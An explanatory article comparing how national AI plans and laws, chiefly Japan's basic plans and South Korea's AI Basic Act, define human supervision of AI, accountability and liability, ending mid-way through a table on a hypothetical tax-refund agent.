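# Human oversight and responsibility for AI in national AI plans

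## What a national AI plan is and who has duties under it

A national AI plan is a government document that sets out a country's aims for artificial intelligence and the measures its ministries will take to reach them. These documents go by various names, such as strategy, action plan, master plan and basic plan. Most of the text usually concerns research funding, computing power, skills and the use of AI in industry and public services. Many plans also address where a person must supervise an AI system and who is responsible when the system goes wrong. A plan seldom settles either question alone. It operates alongside statutes, decrees and guidelines, and whether a sentence about human supervision binds a company can depend on which of these documents contains it.

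### From strategies to statutes

The United States published three White House reports on AI in 2016, and China issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (Bradley, Wingfield and Metzger, 2021) counted more than 40 states and regional organisations that had published a strategy since 2017. It included any officially adopted set of coordinated policies for maximising AI's benefits and minimising its drawbacks, even one without a budget. Most of these early strategies mentioned human rights, usually in passing. Almost all called for reducing harm, but very few gave any detail on how, though they were often specific about other things. *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (Shackelford, Asare and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 40 strategies and found governments converging on some principles,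 above all public benefit.

The best-known shared principles are the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes them as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They consist of five values (inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability) and five recommendations for national policy. They guide governments but carry no penalties.

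Legislatures then began to pass AI laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, according to the OECD's entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Japan's AI Act came fully into force in September 2025. The Cabinet adopted a first basic plan under it that December and a second in July 2026. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026.

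The turn to statutes is far from universal. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists the United States at federal level, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore among the countries that still regulate AI by sector or by use, rather than through a "horizontal" law that applies one set of rules across the economy. Canada's horizontal bill, from which South Korea took the term "high-impact AI", lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's own rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

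### How far each kind of document binds

A national AI strategy does not create legal duties. China's 2017 plan sets the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, with milestones for 2020 and 2025. Its force is political, since it shows ministries and investors where the state is heading. Chinese companies' obligations come from separate regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* notes that companies can face fines, suspension of their service or criminal proceedings for breaking the binding rules.

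Unlike a strategy, a basic plan is required by statute. Article 18 of Japan's AI Act (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025, Japanese Law Translation) requires the Prime Minister to seek a Cabinet decision on the plan and publish it without delay. The same procedure applies to any change. The Cabinet's decision commits the ministries to the plan. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026) lists the ministry responsible for each measure, so readers can tell which ministry is responsible for a missed task. A private company breaks no rule by ignoring the plan.

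Framework laws set principles, institutions and core duties, and leave the details for later. South Korea's is the fullest example. English texts call it both the "AI Basic Act" and the "AI Framework Act", two translations of the same Korean title (translator's note to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). The act binds companies directly. The Ministry of Science and ICT can order a company to stop or correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars).

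Laws labelled "framework laws" differ in how strongly they bind. Under Article 7 of Japan's Act, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures, but the Act contains no penalties. In Taiwan, the seven principles that the Ministry of Digital Affairs lists in *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, including human autonomy, apply to the government's own promotion of AI.

A decree can fill in what a framework law leaves open. The executive issues it under a power the statute grants, and it has legal force. South Korea issued its Enforcement Decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect. The Act leaves some major questions to decree, including how much computing power a developer must use in training before special safety duties apply, and which further uses of AI count as high-impact. The law's reach therefore depends partly on numbers and lists that the National Assembly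 did not vote on.

Guidelines rank below decrees and are usually not binding. In April 2024, two Japanese ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which ask companies to identify risks and take measures voluntarily. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that the country promotes AI safety mainly through soft law. South Korea's ministry also published guidelines on the day the AI Basic Act took effect. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, describes both the decree and the guidelines as interpretive and not legally binding. This is correct only for the guidelines, because the decree is legally binding.

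Documents that rank below a statute can still change its effect. Park argues that the South Korean ministry used the decree, notices and guidelines to change the logic of the Act without amending it, so that a law meant to protect people affected by AI now mainly protects the customers of AI suppliers. Park chaired the group whose draft became a model for the government's amendment proposals, and the charge of "bureaucratic rent-seeking" against the ministry is one side of a dispute. But the presidential council on AI accepted that something needed repair. Its action plan of February 2026 contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. One item directs the ministry to work on amending the Act, so the plan has started the revision of a statute that formally outranks it.

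Another kind of document applies only within government. Australia has no general AI law, but its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, in effect since September 2024, required each federal agency to name an accountable official within 90 days and publish a statement on its use of AI within six months. A government can make such rules stricter than any it sets for companies because it is directing its own staff.

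### The people and bodies with a part to play

In a system that screens loan applications, the developer builds and supplies the model, and the deployer, here a bank, uses it or offers a service built on it. One company can be both. Shin & Kim, a South Korean law firm, gives the example of a business that develops generative AI and also runs a loan-screening service with it. Countries define the two roles somewhat differently, so a deployer in one country may have a different status in another.

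The individual supervisor works inside the bank, perhaps as a loan officer who reads the system's recommendation and can reject it. This person is the easiest actor to overlook in a legal text, since the duty to arrange supervision normally falls on the company. But South Korea's draft decree included the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system among the items it listed for high-impact AI, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

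The applicant is the affected person, which South Korean law defines as someone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. The law separately defines a "user" as someone who receives the product or service. If the bank bought the system from a supplier, the bank may be the user, while the applicant has no contract with the supplier and may not know that the system exists. Most of the Act's protective duties are owed to users, and Park objects that AI affects people whether or not they have a contract.

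The regulator is a public body outside the bank that can investigate companies and issue orders. Under South Korea's Act, the regulator is the Ministry of Science and ICT. In countries without a general AI law, it may be a privacy commissioner or a financial authority. An AI safety institute tests models and advises on their risks, but others have to act on the results. Japan's second basic plan calls for a mechanism to carry its institute's findings into ministry rules and operations, which suggests that the findings were not yet reliably reaching the ministries.

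A coordinating body at the top decides which ministry does what, but does not oversee any particular AI system. In Japan, the Prime Minister chairs the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, and all the other ministers are deputies or members. The headquarters drafts the basic plan and can request documents and explanations from public bodies. South Korea's President chairs the equivalent council, which English sources call the National AI Committee, the National AI Strategy Committee or the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy.

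### Two meanings of "oversight"

Human oversight is supervision of a working AI system by a person who can understand, correct, override or stop it, such as the loan officer who can overrule the bank's system. Policy documents also use "oversight" for the work of an inspector who visits the bank to examine its records, but the inspector is supervising a company. CADE's entry on Switzerland uses both meanings within a few lines. It lists "oversight responsibilities" for the data protection commissioner, the financial regulator and others, and "human oversight" as a theme of the government's 2020 strategy.

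South Korea's AI Framework Act covers both human supervision of AI and government supervision of companies. *South Korea's AI Framework Act and Its Obligations for Businesses* (Kang, 2025) lists human management and supervision among the measures that companies must take for high-impact AI. The Act also lets the ministry demand data from a company, enter its offices and inspect its books. An inspector can therefore check, for example, whether a bank has appointed someone to supervise its AI.

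The loan officer and the inspector cannot do each other's work. The officer sees one application at a time, early enough to change the outcome, but may never notice that the system rejects applicants from one district twice as often as those from another. An inspector with a year of records can find that pattern, but by then the applicants have gone elsewhere. If "strong oversight" in a plan covers only one of these roles, it leaves a gap, and the wording often makes it hard to tell which role is covered.

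### Accountability and liability

Suppose the system misreads an applicant's income, the loan officer approves the refusal, and the applicant loses a house. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for that decision. The bank has to say why it refused the loan, who approved the refusal, and what it will do about the error. Liability is the legal duty to compensate. It raises other questions, such as whether the bank or the developer was at fault, whether the mistake caused the loss, and how much the loss was worth.

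The duty to explain a decision and the duty to compensate for harm can each arise without the other. If a bank refuses a loan and the applicant gets the same loan on the same terms from another bank that afternoon, there may be nothing to compensate, but the first bank still has to explain its decision. A company can also pay for damage without ever finding out why its system failed. A regulator's fine differs from both because the money goes to the state, not the applicant.

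Japan deals with accountability and liability in separate documents. Its second basic plan describes human agency as the capacity to fulfil accountability for decisions, while a draft guide on civil liability considers how existing law on wrongful harm applies when somebody uses AI. In ordinary English, "responsibility" covers both. When the Cabinet Office writes of "the blurring of the locus of responsibility", it could mean that nobody can explain a decision, or that nobody can tell who should pay for it. It probably means both, but the two problems have different remedies.

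### Agentic AI

That phrase appears in the plan's discussion of agentic AI, meaning systems that repeatedly plan how to reach a goal, carry out the plan, check the result and revise their steps. *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party, contrasts them with earlier generative AI, which "answered questions"; agentic systems use outside tools and databases and complete tasks without instructions at every step. In the loan example, an older system gives the officer a score, while an agentic one might request missing documents, query a credit register, refuse the application and send the letter.

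Much of the existing language on supervision assumes that an AI system produces a score as advice, which a supervisor can review before anyone acts on it. An agent doesn't wait for review unless somebody designs in a pause, so several of its steps may already have had effects outside the bank by the time a person looks. An agent's actions are also harder to explain. South Korea's Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include agents, with "various levels of autonomy", but its duty to explain concerns the results and the main criteria behind them. An agent's harmful step may have come long before the final result, for instance when it queried the register under the wrong name.

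Japan's Cabinet Office gave the rise of agentic AI as the main change since its first basic AI plan, which was less than seven months old when the second replaced it. It lists uncertainty about responsibility and large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions among the risks of this technology. The new plan tells ministries to write rules for public bodies that introduce AI agents, rather than setting them itself. It describes the possible forms of human responsibility, including a person "in the loop" or "on the loop", as still under discussion.

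## How plans set aims and turn them into tasks

Japan's government wants the country to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Cabinet put that aim into its first basic plan, adopted on 23 December 2025, and kept it in the second, adopted on 14 July 2026. Neither plan gives a test for AI-friendliness, but *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) shows that ministers mainly had in mind a country where people use AI. Japan is short of workers, its people make little use of AI at work or at home, and its investment lags behind even some smaller economies. By 2025, its gap with faster-growing countries in usage and private investment had widened. To increase use, the government started with its own staff, and by July 2026 it had rolled out GENAI, an in-house generative AI service, to about 180,000 of them.

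### Japan's principles and pillars

The second plan has four principles: promote innovation while mitigating risks; try, learn and try again; respond quickly to change; and run domestic and international policy together. The second principle is new since December. It encourages every organisation to try AI first, and not to be held back by precedent or a belief that it can't make mistakes. This is quite a change for a civil service. It also makes supervision more important, because people who learn by trial and error will make errors, and somebody has to catch the ones that would harm a citizen.

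The measures fall under four pillars. "Adopt AI" covers the use of AI in government, industry and science. "Create AI" covers data centres, chips, models and researchers. "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" covers testing, guidelines, cyber defence and international rules, and "Collaborate with AI" covers jobs, education and the division of work between people and machines. Human oversight has no pillar of its own. The plan puts its definitions of the human role and its review of who bears losses under "Collaborate with AI", so a reader who looked only at the governance chapter would miss them.

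### From pillar to task

Japan's handling of personal data is the clearest example of a broad aim becoming a task for a specific body. Companies need a great deal of data to build AI, but Japan's privacy law could require a person's consent before anyone shared their data with a third party. Under the pillar on adoption, the first plan told the Personal Information Protection Commission to examine this requirement and aim for an early amendment bill. The amendment became law less than seven months later. It waives consent where the recipient uses the data only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics, and it sets penalties for breaking the conditions. In the second plan, the Cabinet Office of Japan tells the Commission to prepare the detailed regulations.

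The data task was meant to end in a bill, but the task on liability has no end point. In December 2025 the Cabinet put the economy ministry in charge of considering a framework for civil liability when AI causes an accident. In July 2026 it moved the lead to the Cabinet Office and changed the task to "continuously examine" how to allocate responsibility. Liability is a harder problem than a consent exemption, though, and the July plan does contain firmer tasks for protecting people, such as expanding advice services for those whom AI has harmed.

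Where several ministries share a measure, a double circle (◎) marks the one that coordinates the others. The mark does not always make clear who is in charge, because the plan twice orders rules for public bodies that introduce AI agents, each time with a different lead. The Digital Agency leads in the adoption chapter, where the entry also promotes better and more efficient operations. The Cabinet Office leads in the governance chapter, where the entry deals with citizens' rights, transparency and fairness. The two entries may turn out to refer to the same set of rules, but if those rules come late or favour efficiency over fairness, each office can blame the other.

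Both plans give few numbers. In December the Cabinet promised to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI safety institute immediately, using the British institute, which has about 200 people, as a benchmark. The July plan calls for more staff but doesn't give a figure.

### Responsible agile governance

The second plan's approach to risk goes by the name "responsible agile governance". The idea is that AI changes too fast for a government to write rules once and leave them alone, and that government rules are in any case not enough. The plan therefore combines three kinds of response:

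- **Institutional responses** are changes to laws, guidelines and the way ministries apply them. The Cabinet Office and other ministries must keep reviewing these as the technology changes, and the review extends to the AI Act itself.
- **Technical responses** are controls and standards that developers build into the design of an AI model, together with tests against those standards.
- **Organisational management responses** take place inside the company or public body that uses AI. Managers follow new risks and incidents, teach staff about AI and make clear who is responsible for what.

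For the bank whose AI agent can refuse a loan and send the letter, an institutional response might be official guidance on when a lender may let an agent refuse an application. A technical response would be a built-in pause before the letter goes out. An organisational response would be to give a particular loan officer the job of checking refusals, and the time to do it, because the pause achieves little if nobody has that job.

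The government directly controls only the institutional part. It can fund tests and publish standards, but developers have to build the controls and banks have to organise the checking, and Japan's AI Act has no penalties for those that don't. This may change, as the Cabinet Office's expert panel on AI strategy received plans in October 2026 for a seven-member working group on legal reform, according to the Japanese news report *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The group would focus on highly capable AI that could seriously endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour, and its agenda includes amending the AI Act.

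### A new plan every year

Japan's Cabinet intends to revise its AI basic plan every year. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) adds that the government will monitor progress through benchmarks and key performance indicators (KPIs), which it has not yet settled. A six-member working group, which includes the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, was due to start in November 2026, consider whether the present indicators are suitable, and decide on KPIs and a monitoring method by the end of March 2027. The government expects the third plan around June 2027, so the second plan may have only about three months left when these decisions are made.

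The first plan mentioned AI agents only in passing, but frequent revision meant ministers could correct that within months instead of waiting out a five-year cycle. Frequent revision also makes it easy to postpone difficult questions to the next edition. In July the Cabinet left open which judgements people should be responsible for. In October officials were asking the expert panel what society should entrust to AI, what people should do themselves, and who should answer for the results.

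### Aims in other countries

South Korea's action plan of February 2026 is much longer, with 99 tasks. A long list makes it possible to count the tasks ministries have finished, but it doesn't ensure that they finish them. Even tasks set by the AI Basic Act have run late. The Stimson Center notes that the science ministry promised a draft of the enforcement decree by the end of June 2025 and published it on 8 September. By July 2026 the ministry had not dealt with the AI policy centre that the act provides for.

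On 6 November 2026 the presidential council that had approved the action plan adopted a "legislative framework", which tells ministries how to go about writing AI laws. The reason was a flood of bills. 박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, a report in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, counts 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months of the current National Assembly, against 170 in the four years of the previous one. The framework sorts AI laws into four areas: developing AI, spreading it through other industries, securing safety and trust, and preventing misuse. It also gives ministries four directions:

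- centre legislation on the AI Basic Act;
- fill the legal gaps in defence and security;
- make the rules more predictable for businesses;
- respond at once when AI causes harm.

Under the framework, ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. The council's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said consistent laws would reassure the public and let companies plan ahead (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). A bank, for example, would find it easier to work out its duties from one amended act than from a dozen new ones. However, the framework is addressed to ministries, and members of the National Assembly can still introduce their own bills.

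The United States' AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a blunter aim. Its introduction, by three senior Trump officials, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, describes the goal as "global AI dominance". When announcing the plan, the White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. As in Japan, some tasks name the bodies involved. For example, to help start-ups and academics obtain computing power, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends improving the financial market for computing power and names the federal standards institute, the White House science office and a National Science Foundation programme.

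*White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told ITPro, in *Does the US AI Action Plan add up*, that executive orders had already advanced some of the actions but that many "remain just ideas on a page". In March 2026, the White House followed with a thinner, more targeted document recommending legislation. Its recommendations depend on Congress, whereas a president can order federal agencies to carry out much of the action plan.

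In its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, China's State Council called for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. These targets put more pressure on officials than a wish to be "AI-friendly" because it is clear when officials miss them. The targets also cover agents, which leave a human supervisor less time to step in than other kinds of AI do.

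Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 has three goals: to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. To meet the safety goal, the government relies mainly on existing laws and regulators.

### Comparing 56 strategies by their text

In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers tested the common division of countries into an American camp that favours innovation, a European camp that favours regulation and a Chinese camp in which the state leads. They took the most recent flagship strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a database they co-founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They did not rely on keywords, so two strategies could score alike even if they used different vocabulary.

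Antoine and Chalmers then combined the scores into two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight a text gives to delivering things such as growth, public services and data infrastructure. They also grouped the countries by their profiles across all eight themes, which produced four clusters.

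| Cluster | What marks it out | Some of its members |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Largest cluster; ethics and regulation feature in the mix | Canada, France, Germany, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Stronger emphasis on delivery | Australia, Brazil, Italy, United Kingdom, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Economy and public sector, with no strong lean towards ethics and regulation | China, India, Japan, Singapore |
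| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Light treatment of all eight themes | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The clusters don't match the three camps. EU members are spread over several clusters, and the United States shares one with Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Japan and South Korea, neighbours that both have new AI statutes, are in different clusters.

Antoine and Chalmers's map is persuasive as a description of what governments choose to write about, but much less informative about how they supervise AI. Antoine and Chalmers point out that a country's position depends on which document they score, and that the United States would have landed elsewhere if they had scored its March 2026 legislative recommendations instead of its action plan. The same problem affects China, whose binding rules for companies are in documents they did not score. The amount of text about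 regulation is also a poor indicator of what a government wants from regulation. The American plan contains plenty of text on the subject, but much of it is about removing rules that slow AI down.

Many AI strategies call for ethical AI without relying on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, read 74 strategies published in English and recorded which goals, methods and principles each contained. Ethical use of AI appeared in 68 and support for research in 71, but only 23 included human rights as a goal and fewer than 30 relied on legislation and regulation as a method. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without substantive follow-through. Because they recorded only whether an item was present, a passing mention counts as much as a chapter. Azin and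 Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, report a similar mismatch between ethical aims and regulatory tools, but their finding is hard to rely on because they give their sample only as "15-20" strategies.

A score of this kind cannot show whether the loan officer can overrule the system or whether the applicant can get a refusal reconsidered. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, likewise notes that the human-centred language in Germany's strategy is not, on its own, evidence that the people affected can influence decisions.

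### Whether adoption targets conflict with oversight

Suppose a bank introduces an AI agent because it can process a loan application in seconds. A loan officer who reads every file before the bank sends a refusal uses up much of the time the bank hoped to save. If the bank's managers are trying to meet an adoption target, they have a reason to let the officer read fewer files. This conflict is plausible because Japan's second plan values agentic AI for speeding up decisions and the processing of work, and ties that speed to national strength.

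Governments reply that trust makes adoption faster. In Japan's first plan, the Cabinet accepted that the risks of AI "understandably cause public anxiety", and reasoned that people would try AI more readily once the government had dealt with those risks. The American plan contains a similar argument. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes the plan as supporting AI evaluation to give deployers more confidence and encourage a "try-first" culture. The plan pairs evaluation with regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed the "try-first" idea as "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technology without asking for approval.

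The trust argument is plausible, because a hospital would be foolish to buy a diagnostic system if it couldn't tell whether the system worked. But the plans offer little evidence for the argument. Figures that Japan's Cabinet Office gave its expert panel are compatible with it. In a 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, 38.5 per cent of those in finance, a heavily regulated industry, reported some use or trial of generative AI at their workplace, compared with 17.7 per cent in construction and 8.9 per cent in health and social care. Strict rules evidently haven't kept AI out of Japanese finance. However, chatbots suit office work better than building sites or care homes, which could explain the whole difference.

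The argument that trust speeds up adoption also has a gap, because the trust that matters is that of whoever decides to adopt. A bank may fully trust a system that cuts its costs, even if the system wrongly refuses some good applicants, because the bank loses little by each mistake. The applicants have the most to lose but no say in the purchase. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan*, Klein and Poirier argue that the American plan does little about the risks of AI in credit decisions, at a time when the administration has dismantled the consumer finance regulator that watched over credit scoring.

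In South Korea, the two aims conflicted and the government had to choose between them. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups in December 2025, 98 per cent said they were not ready to comply with the AI Basic Act. The government decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties still apply, and companies that need time to prepare may well comply better later. The Stimson Center reports that civil society groups see the Act as a law without consequences for those who break it.

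Critics can also point to what governments measure. The Japanese survey counted a workplace as using AI if it had introduced the technology throughout, in some departments or only for those who wanted it, or was only running a trial. The result shows how far AI has spread, but not whether anyone checks its output. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute, told the expert panel that adopting AI is a means and not an end. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group on KPIs will discuss how to measure AI's contribution to changing the way organisations work, and whether to count public and private investment. Both measures would be more informative than an adoption rate, but the government would still not learn from them whether people supervise AI.

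Besides adoption, a plan could measure the share of public bodies that have named a supervisor for each AI system, how often supervisors overrule the system, or how long an affected person waits for an explanation. These figures are harder to interpret than an adoption rate. For example, if a supervisor never overrules the system, the system may be excellent or the supervisor may have stopped reading the files.

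## How plans define the role of the human supervisor

Before a government can measure how well people supervise AI, it has to decide what a supervisor does. Japan's second basic plan deals with this in a footnote. The main text promises to rework the country's institutions for an age of AI agents, so that people can solve problems with AI "while retaining responsibility for decision-making". To the word "responsibility", the Cabinet Office of Japan attaches three descriptions of the human role:

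- **Human in the loop:** people take part directly in the process by which the AI carries out a task.
- **Human on the loop:** people handle the overall design and monitoring of the process and leave the task itself to the AI.
- **Human in the lead:** people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative in making decisions and creating value.

The discussion is still open, and the Cabinet Office doesn't choose between these concepts, rank them or match them to particular uses of AI. A tax office and a hospital could pick different ones without departing from the plan.

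The labels "in the loop," "on the loop" and "in the lead" don't form a scale, because the first two describe where a person is relative to the work and the third describes who is in control. An official who approves every payment is in the loop, but it is hard to say that the official is in the lead if they approve whatever the AI proposes.

"In the lead" also fits awkwardly with the plan's opening chapter, where the Cabinet Office describes AI as evolving from a tool into something "capable of undertaking decision-making and execution" for organisations and society. An organisation that uses AI only as a tool would be declining part of what the plan encourages it to adopt. Perhaps the Cabinet Office means that people should set the direction and let agents decide the details, but that isn't in the footnote.

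### Human agency

The next footnote divides "human agency", the capacity to be accountable for decisions, into the ability to set goals, judgement and critical thinking, accountability, non-cognitive skills and a sense of self-worth.

The July English version uses "accountability" both for the concept being explained and for one of its parts, a circularity introduced by the translation. In the July Japanese text, Japan's Cabinet Office defines human agency with 判断責任, "responsibility for judgement", and uses the loanword アカウンタビリティ, "accountability", only for the part. The June Japanese draft has the same wording, and its English version has "responsibility for judgment". Anyone who compares the two English versions would think that the government had narrowed a broad responsibility to a duty to explain, although the Japanese wording stayed the same.

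The English definition of "on the loop" can also mislead, because it makes humans "responsible for" design and monitoring, while the Japanese verb, 担う, means to take on a job. The definition assigns these tasks to people but leaves open whether they are accountable for what the AI does.

The idea of human agency came out of a working group on human capabilities that met three times in February and March 2026. Its members were worried about "AI shallow thinking", in which somebody reads a thorough and plausible answer from an AI, feels they have thought enough, and passes it on. Japan's Cabinet Office summarised the group's interim conclusions in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a discussion paper on revising the first plan. The paper described human agency as the basis on which people judge for themselves, have purposes, take on responsibility and live in relationships with others.

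This account of a good supervisor describes the person's character and skills, but very little of the job. A tax official with sound judgement and self-worth could still have to approve 300 refunds in a morning, without access to the records behind them. The plan's measures under this heading mostly concern education, such as liberal arts and offline learning, and new ways of working. They would help produce people who can question an AI system, but employers also have to give those people the time and authority to do it.

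### What changed between the drafts

Japan's first plan, of December 2025, used none of the three labels and did not mention human agency. In it, the Cabinet Office promised to develop "human capabilities" and to keep exploring how people and AI should divide their roles. The labels appeared in drafts over the following months, as officials and their advisers turned their attention to AI agents.

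The April discussion paper used two labels for the human role, "in the loop" and "on the loop". A member of the working group complained that organisations were starting to put people in the loop only so that somebody would take responsibility. The member proposed "on the loop" as an alternative, in which AI does everything automatically and people do the overall design. The term thus entered Japan's discussion partly in response to a problem with the older one.

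The April paper also gave a stricter definition of "in the loop", which required a person to make appropriate judgements while the agent worked, so that it did the task properly. A note warned that this might stop working as AI improved, because people might become unable to check its decisions, or managers might believe the AI over the person checking it.

By June the government had added "in the lead", without explaining where the phrase came from, and had cut both the warning and the requirement of appropriate judgement. That left direct involvement. This weakened the definition, because an official who presses "approve" without reading anything is directly involved in the process and so would meet the definition that the Cabinet adopted in July, though not the April one.

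The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, raised the vagueness of the labels in its response to the June draft, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026). It asked how much human involvement each label required, including when and how often, and wanted future guidelines to specify this. It also asked how "in the loop" could be compatible with AI agents at all, and requested the source of the footnotes. Another commenter wanted the government to tie the labels to specific uses and levels of risk, so that companies could apply the right controls in high-risk fields without becoming too cautious to use AI there.

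Japan's government agreed that human involvement should depend on use and risk, and said it would bear the comments in mind when it drew up guidelines, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, *「人工知能基本計画（素案）」に対する意見募集結果概要* (2026). The July plan kept the three definitions unchanged and gave no source for them.

The consultation changed the Japanese name for agentic AI. The June draft used 自律行動型AI, roughly "autonomously acting AI". A commenter objected that this sounded as though people would leave decisions entirely to the AI, and that it conflicted with the footnote on people in and on the loop. The government agreed and switched to エージェント型AI, "agent-type AI". The new name avoids implying that the AI has no supervisor, but the change did not make the supervisor's role any clearer.

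The Japanese government's expert panel pressed the same point on 26 June. The meeting's minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回） 議事概要* (Cabinet Office, 2026), record Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC saying that companies now had to decide at which stage a person steps in and who bears final responsibility, and that each was doing so in its own way. Naganuma wanted to move beyond agreeing that human involvement is necessary. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo noted that the plan had little on accountability and warned against leaving areas where nobody is responsible.

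### Where the labels came from

Engineers used the term "human in the loop" long before modern AI, for control systems and simulators in which a person's actions formed part of the feedback. Debates about military robots later made the contrast with "on the loop" familiar. In 2012, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons into three groups by the human role. Weapons with a person in the loop could use force only on a human command. Those with a person on the loop could select a target and fire by themselves, but an operator watched and could override them. The third group had people out of the loop altogether.

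The European Commission's expert group on AI brought the vocabulary into civilian policy in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, which described people as in the loop, on the loop or in command. A person in the loop could intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought was often neither possible nor desirable. A person on the loop could intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A person in command could oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it in a given situation.

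Japan's footnote resembles this trio, though that alone doesn't prove that officials took it from there. The older definitions are more exact in two places. The European group specified how often a person in the loop must be able to step in, which is part of what the Japanese business federation was asking. The military definition let the operator override the weapon, whereas Japan's definition of "on the loop" mentions only design and monitoring. Someone who watches an agent on a screen but can't stop it would meet Japan's definition. Article 14 of the EU's later AI Act lists what a supervisor must be able to do instead of relying on such labels.

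"In the lead" is the least settled of the Japanese labels. Business leaders also use it. Business Chief's *Why Accenture CEO Julie Sweet Says AI Must be Human-Centric* quotes the CEO telling a Davos audience that the future of AI and companies is "human in the lead". Like "in command", the phrase suggests authority over the whole enterprise. But Japan's definition doesn't mention a power to refuse AI, and it adds "value creation", which is more a business aim than a safeguard.

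### Refusing AI, and keeping control of it

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, issued in September 2021 by an expert committee under the science ministry, define the human role from the user's perspective. Under the norms, people should be free to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides, and to leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation at any time. The norms also treat humans as ultimately responsible for AI, but carry no penalties of their own.

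The first two of these rights suit members of the public, whom none of the three Japanese labels covers. A taxpayer could ask for a human official at the start, or stop using the agent halfway through. The power to suspend the system has to belong to somebody inside the organisation, because no country would let one taxpayer halt everybody's refunds, but the norms refer only to humans in general. People also can't use the right to refuse a service if they don't know that AI is providing it.

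On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham was concerned about the most advanced AI, which might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The first of his four proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

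Human control in this sense can exist with very little supervision of individual decisions. An agent remains under human control if it shuts down whenever its operators tell it to, even if no official reviews its refund decisions. Officials could also approve every refund while researchers at the company that built the model were losing control over how its successor behaved. Burnham's principle and Japan's footnote address different dangers, so a government that has dealt with one still has to deal with the other.

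### One tax refund under three labels

Suppose a tax office uses an agent that gathers a taxpayer's records, decides the refund and pays it. The agent confuses the files of two taxpayers with the same name and sends one of them the other's refund. The plan keeps responsibility with "people" but doesn't say which people, so the last column below gives the most natural reading of each label.

| Label | Who acts | Who can stop the payment in time | Who is responsible |
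|---|---|---|---|
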